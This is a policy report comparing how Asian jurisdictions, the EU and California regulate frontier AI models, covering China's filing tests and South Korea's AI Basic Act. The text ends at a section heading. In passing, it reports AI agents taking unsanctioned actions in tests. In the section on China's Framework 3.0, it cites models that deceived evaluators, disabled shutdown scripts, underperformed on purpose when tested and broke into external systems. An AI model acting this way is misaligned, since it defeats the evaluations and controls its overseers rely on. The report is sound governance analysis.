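# How Asian AI laws differ, and what that means for coordinating the safety of frontier models

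## What is frontier AI oversight, and why do Asia's rules matter to it?

Frontier AI oversight is the body of laws, tests and institutions through which governments try to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI models. Older AI rules mostly cover particular uses, such as loan scoring or medical diagnosis, while frontier oversight covers the models themselves and the few companies that train them. Asian governments approach it in very different ways. China requires companies to submit public AI services to the authorities, South Korea puts duties on developers whose models pass a computing threshold, and Vietnam sorts AI systems by risk. Japan, Singapore and India rely mainly on guidance and voluntary testing. A developer that offers one model across the region therefore falls under several sets of rules.

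### Models, compute and tests

A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering patients' questions, and companies can build it into many products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal concept of general-purpose AI to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. It loses that status when newer models overtake it, though it remains just as general.

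Governments single out frontier models because some dangers appear only in them. Schwab and colleagues list substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking ability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. The last has already been observed. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs.

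To decide which models count as advanced, lawmakers often turn to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb: about six operations for every parameter of the model and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens would need roughly

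6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This number appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training begins, while nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. But it is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold matches the frontier less well over time, and it can miss a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

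A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a paid service or an app, so they can watch for misuse, fix faults and cut off access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with modest skill can often retrain one to remove its safeguards. Regulators therefore have most of their opportunity to influence an open-weight model before its release.

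A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may measure whether a model helps a novice plan an attack, or they may play the attacker and try to make it break its restrictions, which is known as red-teaming. Schwab and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which checks whether a claim about a model is true, for instance through an audit or a certificate. Several governments have set up safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI or develop methods for testing it. Few can act on a bad result, and in the jurisdictions in the study, governments created almost every evaluation body without that power.

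That weakness is common across the field because so much of AI governance is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and frameworks that create no legally enforceable duty. Binding law means statutes and regulations that authorities can enforce. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. The precise definitions mostly appear in strategies and guidance, where they have the least effect.

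A document's title is a poor guide to how binding it is. Japan's AI law is a full act of parliament, yet only one of its 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies, and none carries a penalty, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers explains in *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japanese AI law. Soft law can also constrain companies in practice, when customers, insurers or public buyers expect them to follow it.

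### A hospital and a model developer

Suppose a hospital deploys a chatbot that answers patients' questions and suggests how urgently they should see a doctor. The model behind it was trained by a technology company, perhaps in another country, that sells the same model to banks, schools and software firms. This arrangement can create two quite different sets of duties.

Application-layer duties depend on how or where an AI system is used. In this case, they could require the hospital to tell patients that they are talking to a machine, keep a clinician ready to step in, and record mistakes. Most of these duties apply because of the medical setting, so few would remain if the hospital used the same chatbot to plan its canteen menus.

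A model-layer duty falls on the developer and concerns the model itself, regardless of who uses it or for what. The developer might have to test whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, guard the weights against theft, or report a serious incident to a regulator.

The hospital and the developer cannot do each other's checks. The hospital can find out that the chatbot misjudges chest pain in elderly patients, but it has no reason, and probably no expertise, to discover that the model can also write malicious software. The developer knows nothing about the hospital's patients or how hurried its staff are. Schwab and colleagues observe that a model's capabilities are established in training and inherited by every system built on it, and that no single application reveals them. In *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (2026), Kashyap reaches a related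 conclusion from the user's side, that assessing the risk takes evidence from both the supplier and the institution that uses the system, including hospitals.

One organization can hold several roles in an AI supply chain. *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an English translation published by the Vietnamese government's news service, VGP, distinguishes three roles: a developer who builds or trains a system, a provider who puts it into circulation under its own name, and a deployer who uses it professionally. Developers include anyone who fine-tunes part of a model (trains it further on new data) and directly controls its parameters or training data. A hospital that downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on its own records could therefore be both developer and deployer, while knowing little about how the original company had trained the model.

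Legislators have so far written far more rules for organizations that use AI, such as hospitals, than for developers. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions cover what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do. A ban on a harmful use usually takes effect once somebody has attempted that use, which may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice but is much less so for a model that can help design a pathogen.

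### Two yardsticks from outside Asia

The EU and California have both written model-layer duties into binding law, and their thresholds serve as reference points for Asian rules.

The EU's AI Act has a special tier for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also add a model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. In its guidance, the Commission describes the threshold as a way to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and estimates that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros.

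Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

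The Act's rules for institutions that use AI, such as hospitals, will take effect later than its rules for model makers. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). For now, European regulators have firmer powers over the makers of frontier models than over many of the institutions that use them for sensitive purposes, while the reverse is true in most of Asia.

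California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to fall into the EU's systemic-risk tier but would not meet California's definition. The two laws also categorize harm differently. California's duties apply to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and Schwab and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Gomez and co-authors, report that neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU regime. Even if the two laws adopted the same compute threshold, which would be the easier change, a developer would still have to classify the same event under two sets of categories.

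### Asia's two positions

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable general-purpose models. China is the only Asian country that hosts frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues looked for others in Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Taiwan and found none as of 30 July 2026. They checked whether any developer headquartered there had trained a model at or above California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, based on published outside estimates. The threshold is high enough that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also miss it, and missing it does not mean that these five places lack AI industries of their own.

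China's government can therefore regulate domestic frontier developers before they release a model, and even while they are training it. Other Asian governments must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. They can set conditions for access to their markets, decide what their ministries buy, and test the models that arrive, but they have much less say over what goes into training.

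Some analysts conclude that these countries should regulate how AI is deployed rather than the models themselves. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, argues that states without a frontier developer are unlikely to constrain frontier development through domestic law. He points out that even the EU has delayed parts of its AI Act, and that the US government treats control over American AI development as a matter of sovereignty.

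The case for taking Asia's rules seriously is that its markets are large, neighbouring countries tend to copy one another's laws, and its governments have seats in the forums where international norms take shape. How much that influence matters depends on whether a developer can satisfy each country separately. One argument in the literature is that it can, because an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, with full risk assessments for Europe and a thin disclosure elsewhere. By contrast, when the EU tightened its data-protection law, companies rebuilt their systems and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. The opposing argument is that safety measures for frontier models apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market is so expensive that developers follow the strictest rule everywhere.

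Both can be right about different safeguards. A developer can easily turn a chatbot's output filter on in one country and off in the next, so a national rule about filters will probably affect only that country. Removing dangerous knowledge during training is harder to vary by country, because making a second version of the model would mean repeating some of the most expensive work. An Asian rule requiring such removal could affect users far beyond Asia if the market it covered were large enough for the developer to comply rather than leave.

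### The main laws of 2025 and 2026

Five Asian jurisdictions brought significant AI legislation into force between June 2025 and March 2026, but most of the region, including Singapore and Hong Kong, still relies on voluntary guidelines, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *Five Things to Know* (2026). Malaysia may legislate next, since its government expects to table a bill in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

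Taiwan's Presidential Office promulgated the AI Basic Act on 14 January 2026, and under Article 20 it took effect the same day, according to the official gazette, *總統府公報 第 7837號* (2026). Published timelines do not always agree on the dates. The trade news site PPC Land dates the promulgation to 8 January 2025, which cannot be correct because the legislature passed the Act only on 23 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs in *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*.

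Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025, and most of it applied from 4 June (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*). The provisions on the government's AI plan and strategy headquarters followed on 1 September. South Korea promulgated its law on 21 January 2025 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025), with a starting date a year later (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, 2025). China's lawmakers approved an amendment to the country's existing cybersecurity law on 28 October 2025 (Xinhua, *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026).

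| Jurisdiction | Law | Passage or promulgation | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Passage 28 May 2025; promulgation 4 June 2025 | 4 June 2025 in part; 1 September 2025 in full |
| China | Cybersecurity Law (amendment) | Passage 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Passage 23 December 2025; promulgation 14 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Promulgation 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
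| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Passage 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 |

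## How does China control AI models before and after release?

China controls AI mainly at the point where a company offers a service to the public. Before launch, the company must submit the service to the authorities and pass tests on its training data and answers. After launch, it must label what the service generates and remove unlawful output. These duties do not depend on training compute or dangerous capabilities, so a simple chatbot and a frontier model go through the same procedure if both serve the Chinese public.

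China has no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has built most of the country's AI regulation through departmental rules, which rank below statutes but bind companies. In China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), Wang Changqing, an official at the China Internet Network Information Center, counted about 20 new AI-related regulations since June 2025. By June 2026, more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI.

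### One chatbot's path to the public

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a language model and wants to release a free chatbot app in China. Its main obligations come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies brought into force on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older internet rules that covered forums, blogs and chat groups. Regulators read it broadly, so the company should assume it covers any chatbot open to the public.

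Algorithm filing takes little effort. The rules date from 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wanted to know how apps rank and recommend content. Within ten working days of launching a service, the company submits its name, the service's form and field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. If the documents are complete, the CAC issues a filing number within 30 working days and publishes the entry.

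Filing the generative AI service is much more demanding. The company submits its security assessment, user agreement, rules for annotating training data, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's office in its province. Provincial officials review the file, can question the model themselves, and then send the case to the CAC in Beijing. In practice, the company cannot open its chatbot to the public until the CAC has accepted the filing, so the procedure works much like a licence, although the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests that a company merely notifies the state. The app must then display the model's name and filing number.

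The process is simpler for a company whose app only calls another company's filed model over the internet. It registers the app with the provincial office and relies on the original filing. A hospital could do this to offer a patient chatbot under its own name. Officials don't have to test the same model hundreds of times, but any weakness they missed in the original review passes to every app built on it.

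### What the tests measure

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in February 2024 in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Both are formally voluntary, but officials judge applications against them, so a company that ignores them is unlikely to get a filing number. These are the pass marks in the 2024 document:

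| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Automated check of training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

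The company must also leave out any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is unlawful or harmful. The cap on refusals prevents a developer from passing by making the model decline every question about Chinese politics, history or religion. The model has to answer many of these questions acceptably.

What counts as acceptable depends on a list of 31 risks. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. Nine cover discrimination, five cover commercial wrongdoing, and seven cover violations of people's rights, including privacy. The remaining two apply to services such as medical advice, where an inaccurate answer can do serious damage. None of the 31 specifically covers help with building a pathogen, autonomous hacking or resistance to shutdown. A general item on content prohibited by Chinese law could cover weapons instructions,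 but testers can satisfy the standard without checking for them in depth.

The pass marks would be hard to reuse for such dangers anyway. A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 risky questions and still pass. A regulator may tolerate that rate when harm builds up over many messages and a keyword filter catches some of the bad answers. The same rate would make little sense for instructions that could cause mass casualties, because a single complete answer may be enough.

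### Duties and penalties after launch

Once the chatbot is running, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the company to stop generating and spreading any unlawful content it discovers, delete it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask the company to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithm works. This gives the state legal means to investigate the model itself, although officials have to know what to ask for.

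Labelling measures in force since 1 September 2025 also require the company to mark the output, both with labels that people can notice, such as a line of text or a spoken cue, and with hidden metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers when a post is AI-generated. A user may ask for a copy without visible marks, but the company must then make the user's responsibility clear and keep a log for at least six months.

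Labelling has become a main target of enforcement. In 2026 the CAC sanctioned several apps for violations, including the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, both owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules.

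The Interim Measures apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and in China's data security and personal information laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the fault. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan (a little over €1 million), which is far below the EU's maximum for model providers. Suspension is therefore a much greater threat to a large Chinese developer than the fine.

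### What the filing system leaves out

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. So the Hangzhou company could train a much stronger successor to its chatbot, test it, and let a thousand of its engineers use it to write code without filing. Laws on personal data and state secrets would still apply, but their requirements do not depend on how capable the model is.

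This gap matters more for frontier models than for ordinary chatbots. In July 2026, Western developers reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during tests. The exemption would have covered a Chinese developer running the same tests. It would also cover a developer whose model weights could be stolen or whose model automates its own research.

A service offered only to customers abroad also lies outside the Interim Measures, because they protect the public inside China. The Measures have no separate rule for publishing a model's weights. Most large Chinese developers have filed chatbots with officials, who have therefore usually seen some version of their models. But the filing covers the developer's own service, including its keyword filters and account controls, and the downloaded weights do not include those protections.

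### Later rules and their legal force

Since 2025 the authorities have added several layers to this system. They differ a good deal in legal force.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Main effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding | Assessment and filing before public launch |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Binding | Visible and hidden marks on output |
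| Cybersecurity Law, AI article | In force January 2026 | Binding law, but addressed to the state | No new duty |
| Rules on companion AI | 2026 | Binding | Limits on emotional companion services |
| Ethics-Safety Guidelines 1.0 | May 2026 | Soft law | Principles for development and use |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | September 2026 | Guidance to courts on existing law | Criteria for liability |
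| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Soft law | Catalogue of risks and countermeasures |
| AI legislation and life-cycle standards | Announced November 2026 | None yet | Unknown |

The amended Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking of these instruments but has the least direct effect. Its AI article commits the state to supporting research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, notes in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the article creates no new legal requirements. The article does give regulators a statutory basis for later rules on AI risk.

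The companion rules are much more concrete. They ban virtual partners for minors but allow, and in principle even encourage, other companion services under defined conditions, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human operator to take over when a user spoke of suicide. These duties apply at the application layer, so the same model would not be subject to them when used as a coding assistant.

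TC260 also issued *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* in May. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes them as a "principle-based and reference technical document", so they are soft law.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its first opinion on AI disputes. Its 24 articles cover civil, intellectual property and criminal cases, including face-swapping and autonomous vehicle accidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026). Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026) reports that the opinion applies the Civil Code and other current laws because China has not yet enacted a dedicated AI law. Such an opinion ranks below a formal judicial interpretation, but lower courts can be expected to follow it.

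For software such as chatbots, the court chose liability based on fault. A patient who acted on a chatbot's wrong advice would have to prove both that the provider was at fault and that the advice caused harm. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a physical body. According to the official commentary, the more autonomously a system acts, the more care its developer and provider owe relative to the user. This could become important for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Courts might also start to consult technical guidelines when deciding what a careful developer would have done, which would give soft law some weight. Still, liability applies only after harm has occurred, and no developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

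### Framework 3.0 on agents, open models and loss of control

Chinese authorities released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance and had issued earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. The framework creates no legal duty, although Mills presents it as a mandate for content and data controls. TC260 says in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that it aims to build a practical consensus on how to prevent and manage AI risks.

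The framework sorts risks into those in the technology itself, those arising from its use, and wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. TC260 proposes technical countermeasures for each group, followed by governance measures and guidance for developers, operators and users. It recommends grading risks by a system's setting, scale of use and level of intelligence. Because of the last criterion, the framework comes closer to singling out frontier models than any binding Chinese rule does.

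TC260 also discusses the behaviour that worries Western safety researchers. It writes that a model may break rules to complete a task, acquire system privileges and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. In a boxed example, it cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, and broke into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the reliability of safety evaluations. In the preface, it also calls for vigilance about models that improve themselves, because people might not be able to foresee or control the pace and direction of the technology.

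Agents get a risk management framework of their own in an appendix. The main text divides their risks into four groups:

- An agent may have too many permissions, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
- It may misunderstand its goal or drift away from it while planning.
- The tools and plug-ins that it calls may contain malicious instructions or false data.
- Its stored memories may leak, or an attacker may corrupt them.

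Before Framework 3.0, TC260 published a 90-page report on agent security that identified eleven threats. According to AI Safety in China, that report is mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and cascading failures, though some of its measures suggest concern about loss of control. Framework 3.0 addresses loss of control more directly. It describes an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate task, decides to attack a computer system and carries out the attack by itself.

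The committee takes a balanced position on open-weight models. It acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safeguards and that a developer cannot repair every copy. But it also says that the makers of closed models design the safety rules alone, that outsiders can hardly audit these models, and that users cannot adapt them. This position suits China, whose developers publish many of their best models, and it is reasonable because the two kinds of release create different problems for an inspector.

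### The legislation announced in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced that the government would speed up AI legislation. Wang promised that it would support data, computing power and algorithms, regulate key uses, and set safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (Phoenix AI Research Institute, 2026), a report from the media group Phoenix, gives the fullest account of the remarks.

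Wang added that developers and operators should strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. In return, the government would offer transition periods, compliance guidance and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. Officials would review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones.

If the standards extend to development, they could close the largest gap in the filing system. A duty to report incidents during training or internal testing would apply before the public used a model. However, "life cycle" is a flexible term, and a standard can cover development while requiring little more than clean training data, as the 2024 requirements already do.

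Much of the coverage presented the plan as a response to the danger that AI might escape human control. Phoenix opens its report with warnings from Silicon Valley, and AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, repeats a description of the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts against that danger. Wang's quoted remarks do not mention loss of control. They describe AI safety in general as a global challenge that no company, industry or country can handle alone.

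President Xi Jinping had been more explicit in July 2026, when he said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the passage. MIRI, a US research and advocacy group, collected such statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so its selection favors that conclusion. But the words are Xi's own, and officials who draft the new rules will know them.

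The government has published neither a draft AI law nor a date for one, and the life-cycle standards have no timetable either. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. According to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a briefing on Chinese AI policy, the 2026 plan again calls for faster progress, but on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI and on separate subjects such as data and computing power. Beijing may therefore pass several narrower laws rather than a single act.

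### Do regulators care about catastrophic risk?

Foreign observers often say that China regulates AI's output and pays little attention to its capabilities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), provides some of the best recent evidence. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference in July, reports that Chinese authorities still focus on information security and content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Developers treated safety mostly as compliance and already found the rules burdensome.

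Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, agrees that *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, has traditionally referred to public safety and social stability. But he thinks this is beginning to change, and he considers Xi's comments on AI safety groundbreaking. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin mainly describes regulators and companies, while Triolo describes a growing community of researchers, institutes and standards bodies.

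Several official and semi-official documents support Graylin's view. The newsletter AI Safety in China found that an emergency-response standard for AI hardly mentions frontier risks. It later reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. China's white paper on arms control flagged the risk of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but left out other weapons risks and cyber misuse.

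Evidence that China also addresses frontier risks has grown, especially in 2026. The first version of TC260's framework, in 2024, already discussed these risks at some length, and AI Safety in China (2025) found that plans for technical standards included them in early 2025. The second version of the framework, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysed, kept the Communist Party's focus on content but responded to the spread of open models and models that reason step by step. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. In September the regulator itself flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

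Some political signals are harder to interpret. AI safety appeared in the Five-Year Plan for the first time in 2026 (AI Safety in China, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026). In September, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Because *anquan* is a broad term, either statement could refer to biological weapons, foreign espionage or online rumours.

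The Hangzhou company could not launch its chatbot if it gave too many unacceptable answers about politics, because it would fail the filing standard. No published pass mark applies if the underlying model hides its abilities from evaluators, even though Framework 3.0 describes that behaviour. The claim is therefore right about the rules that regulators enforce but out of date about the risks they recognise. Graylin's report predates Framework 3.0 by about two months, but the timing explains little, since the framework had included frontier risks from the beginning without changing the filing tests.

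TC260 could still add an evaluation of dangerous capabilities to the filing tests without waiting for a new law, because it writes both the framework and the standard behind those tests. It has recently set up a working group on AI safety, and AI Safety in China suggests watching for the group's updated plan of standards. A test with a pass mark, in a standard that officials use for filing, would be much stronger evidence of a shift than another framework.

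### Authority and expertise

Such a test would also need somebody qualified to run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the bodies that know most about testing models often lack power and the agencies with power lack specialised testing skills. For China, it names the CAC, the NDRC, the army, and the ministries responsible for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security. None of them has clear authority to evaluate frontier risk.

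The CAC has the most direct authority over public chatbots because it decides on filings and can sanction providers. Its experience is in online content. The NDRC is promoting the planned legislation but focuses mainly on economic development. The industry ministry gets technical support from CAICT, whose benchmark now includes frontier risks, though a poor score alone does not keep a model off the market.

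Much of the technical skill is outside these agencies. Triolo regards the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of frontier models, partly because it trains large models itself. In Beijing, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance focus more on which risks to test for and how to define them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in 2025, connects several such organisations.

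Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might evaluate, so giving it legal power would create a conflict of interest. The planned legislation could assign evaluation to an independent body or give the CAC the staff to do it. Wang named no agency for the role in the reported remarks from the November announcement.

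## Which models does South Korea's AI Basic Act catch, and what must their developers do?

South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety duties on the developer of an AI system only if the system took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, uses state-of-the-art technology, and is capable of broad and serious harm. A few American models probably meet the compute condition, but the government has not publicly named any model that meets all three conditions. Most of the Act's other duties concern AI-generated content and the use of AI in sensitive fields such as hiring and health care.

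The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, after a committee had merged nineteen bills. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces the safety duties to the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and partly to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Legislators knew the text had flaws, and the chair of the judiciary committee proposed passing it first and fixing it later by amendment.

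The Ministry of Science and ICT then filled in the details through a binding Enforcement Decree and a set of non-binding guidelines. Park argues that the ministry used this rulemaking to shrink the law's scope instead of asking parliament to amend it.

### Transparency, high-impact AI and high-performance AI

The official English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute places the main duties in Articles 31 to 35. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, matches them to articles of the Decree.

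| Track | What triggers it | Act | Decree | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Offering generative or high-impact AI to users | Article 31 | Article 23 | Notify users; label generated output |
| High-impact AI | Use in a listed field, with a potentially serious effect on people | Articles 33–35 | Articles 25, 27 and 28 | Check the system's status; manage risk; explain results; keep a person in charge |
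| High-performance AI | Training compute, state-of-the-art technology and severity of risk | Article 32 | Article 24 | Assess and reduce risk; handle incidents; report to the ministry |

Transparency duties fall on the company that provides a service to users, whether or not it developed the model, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The company must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and mark what the AI generates. For ordinary output, it can use a watermark that only software can read if it also gives users one readable notice. Deepfakes must always carry a label that people can recognise. These rules cause companies the most trouble in practice. By late September 2026, 212 of the 461 online queries to the government's help desk concerned transparency, according to 조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

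The Act defines high-impact AI by how a system is used. It lists ten fields, including energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, police use of biometric data, loans and student assessment, and the government can add others by decree. A system in one of these fields qualifies only if it could also seriously affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The ministry's guideline gives much weight to whether a person makes the real decision. In the legal column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the lawyer 이근우 (2026) contrasts a program that corrects spelling in job applications with one that ranks the applicants. The ranking program may well count as high-impact even if a manager signs off every list, because a manager who merely copies the ranking is not making the real decision.

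The government says that no domestic service counts as high-impact yet, though highly automated vehicles could in future, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. A general-purpose model does not become high-impact just because it is powerful. Eichen notes that if a company builds such a model into a high-impact system, the guidance treats that company as a developer. A supplier that turned a general-purpose model into an autonomous diagnostic tool for hospitals would therefore have a developer's duties for the tool.

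### The three conditions in the Decree

Only the rules on high-performance AI create model-layer duties. Under Article 24 of the Decree, a system must meet all of these conditions:

- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its level of risk could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The draft Decree of September 2025 contained only the compute figure and left the other two criteria to a ministerial notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The final version contains all three, so the ministry cannot drop or loosen one by notice alone. The government has since approved a revised Decree to accompany amendments to the Act, as MLex reports in *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*. The revision kept all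 three criteria, which ZDNet Korea (2026) still listed on 14 November in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*.

Compute is the easiest condition to check. The Decree's threshold is the total number of operations used in training, however long they take. Some English summaries get this wrong. Eichen, for instance, gives the threshold in operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed.

The technology that meets the state-of-the-art condition changes as the field advances. As chips become cheaper, many unremarkable models will pass 10^26 FLOP, and this condition can exclude them without any change to the number. But it could also exempt a model too early. Two years after launch, a developer could argue that its model no longer uses state-of-the-art technology, even if the model can still help an attacker as much as it could at launch.

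The severity condition is partly circular, because a developer has to judge the risk to find out whether the law requires a risk assessment. A company that tests whether its model can help with biological weapons may find evidence that brings the model under the Act, and it would have less such evidence if it skipped the test. The ministry could correct for this by demanding information, but it would first need a reason to suspect a particular model.

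### Two models and the compute threshold

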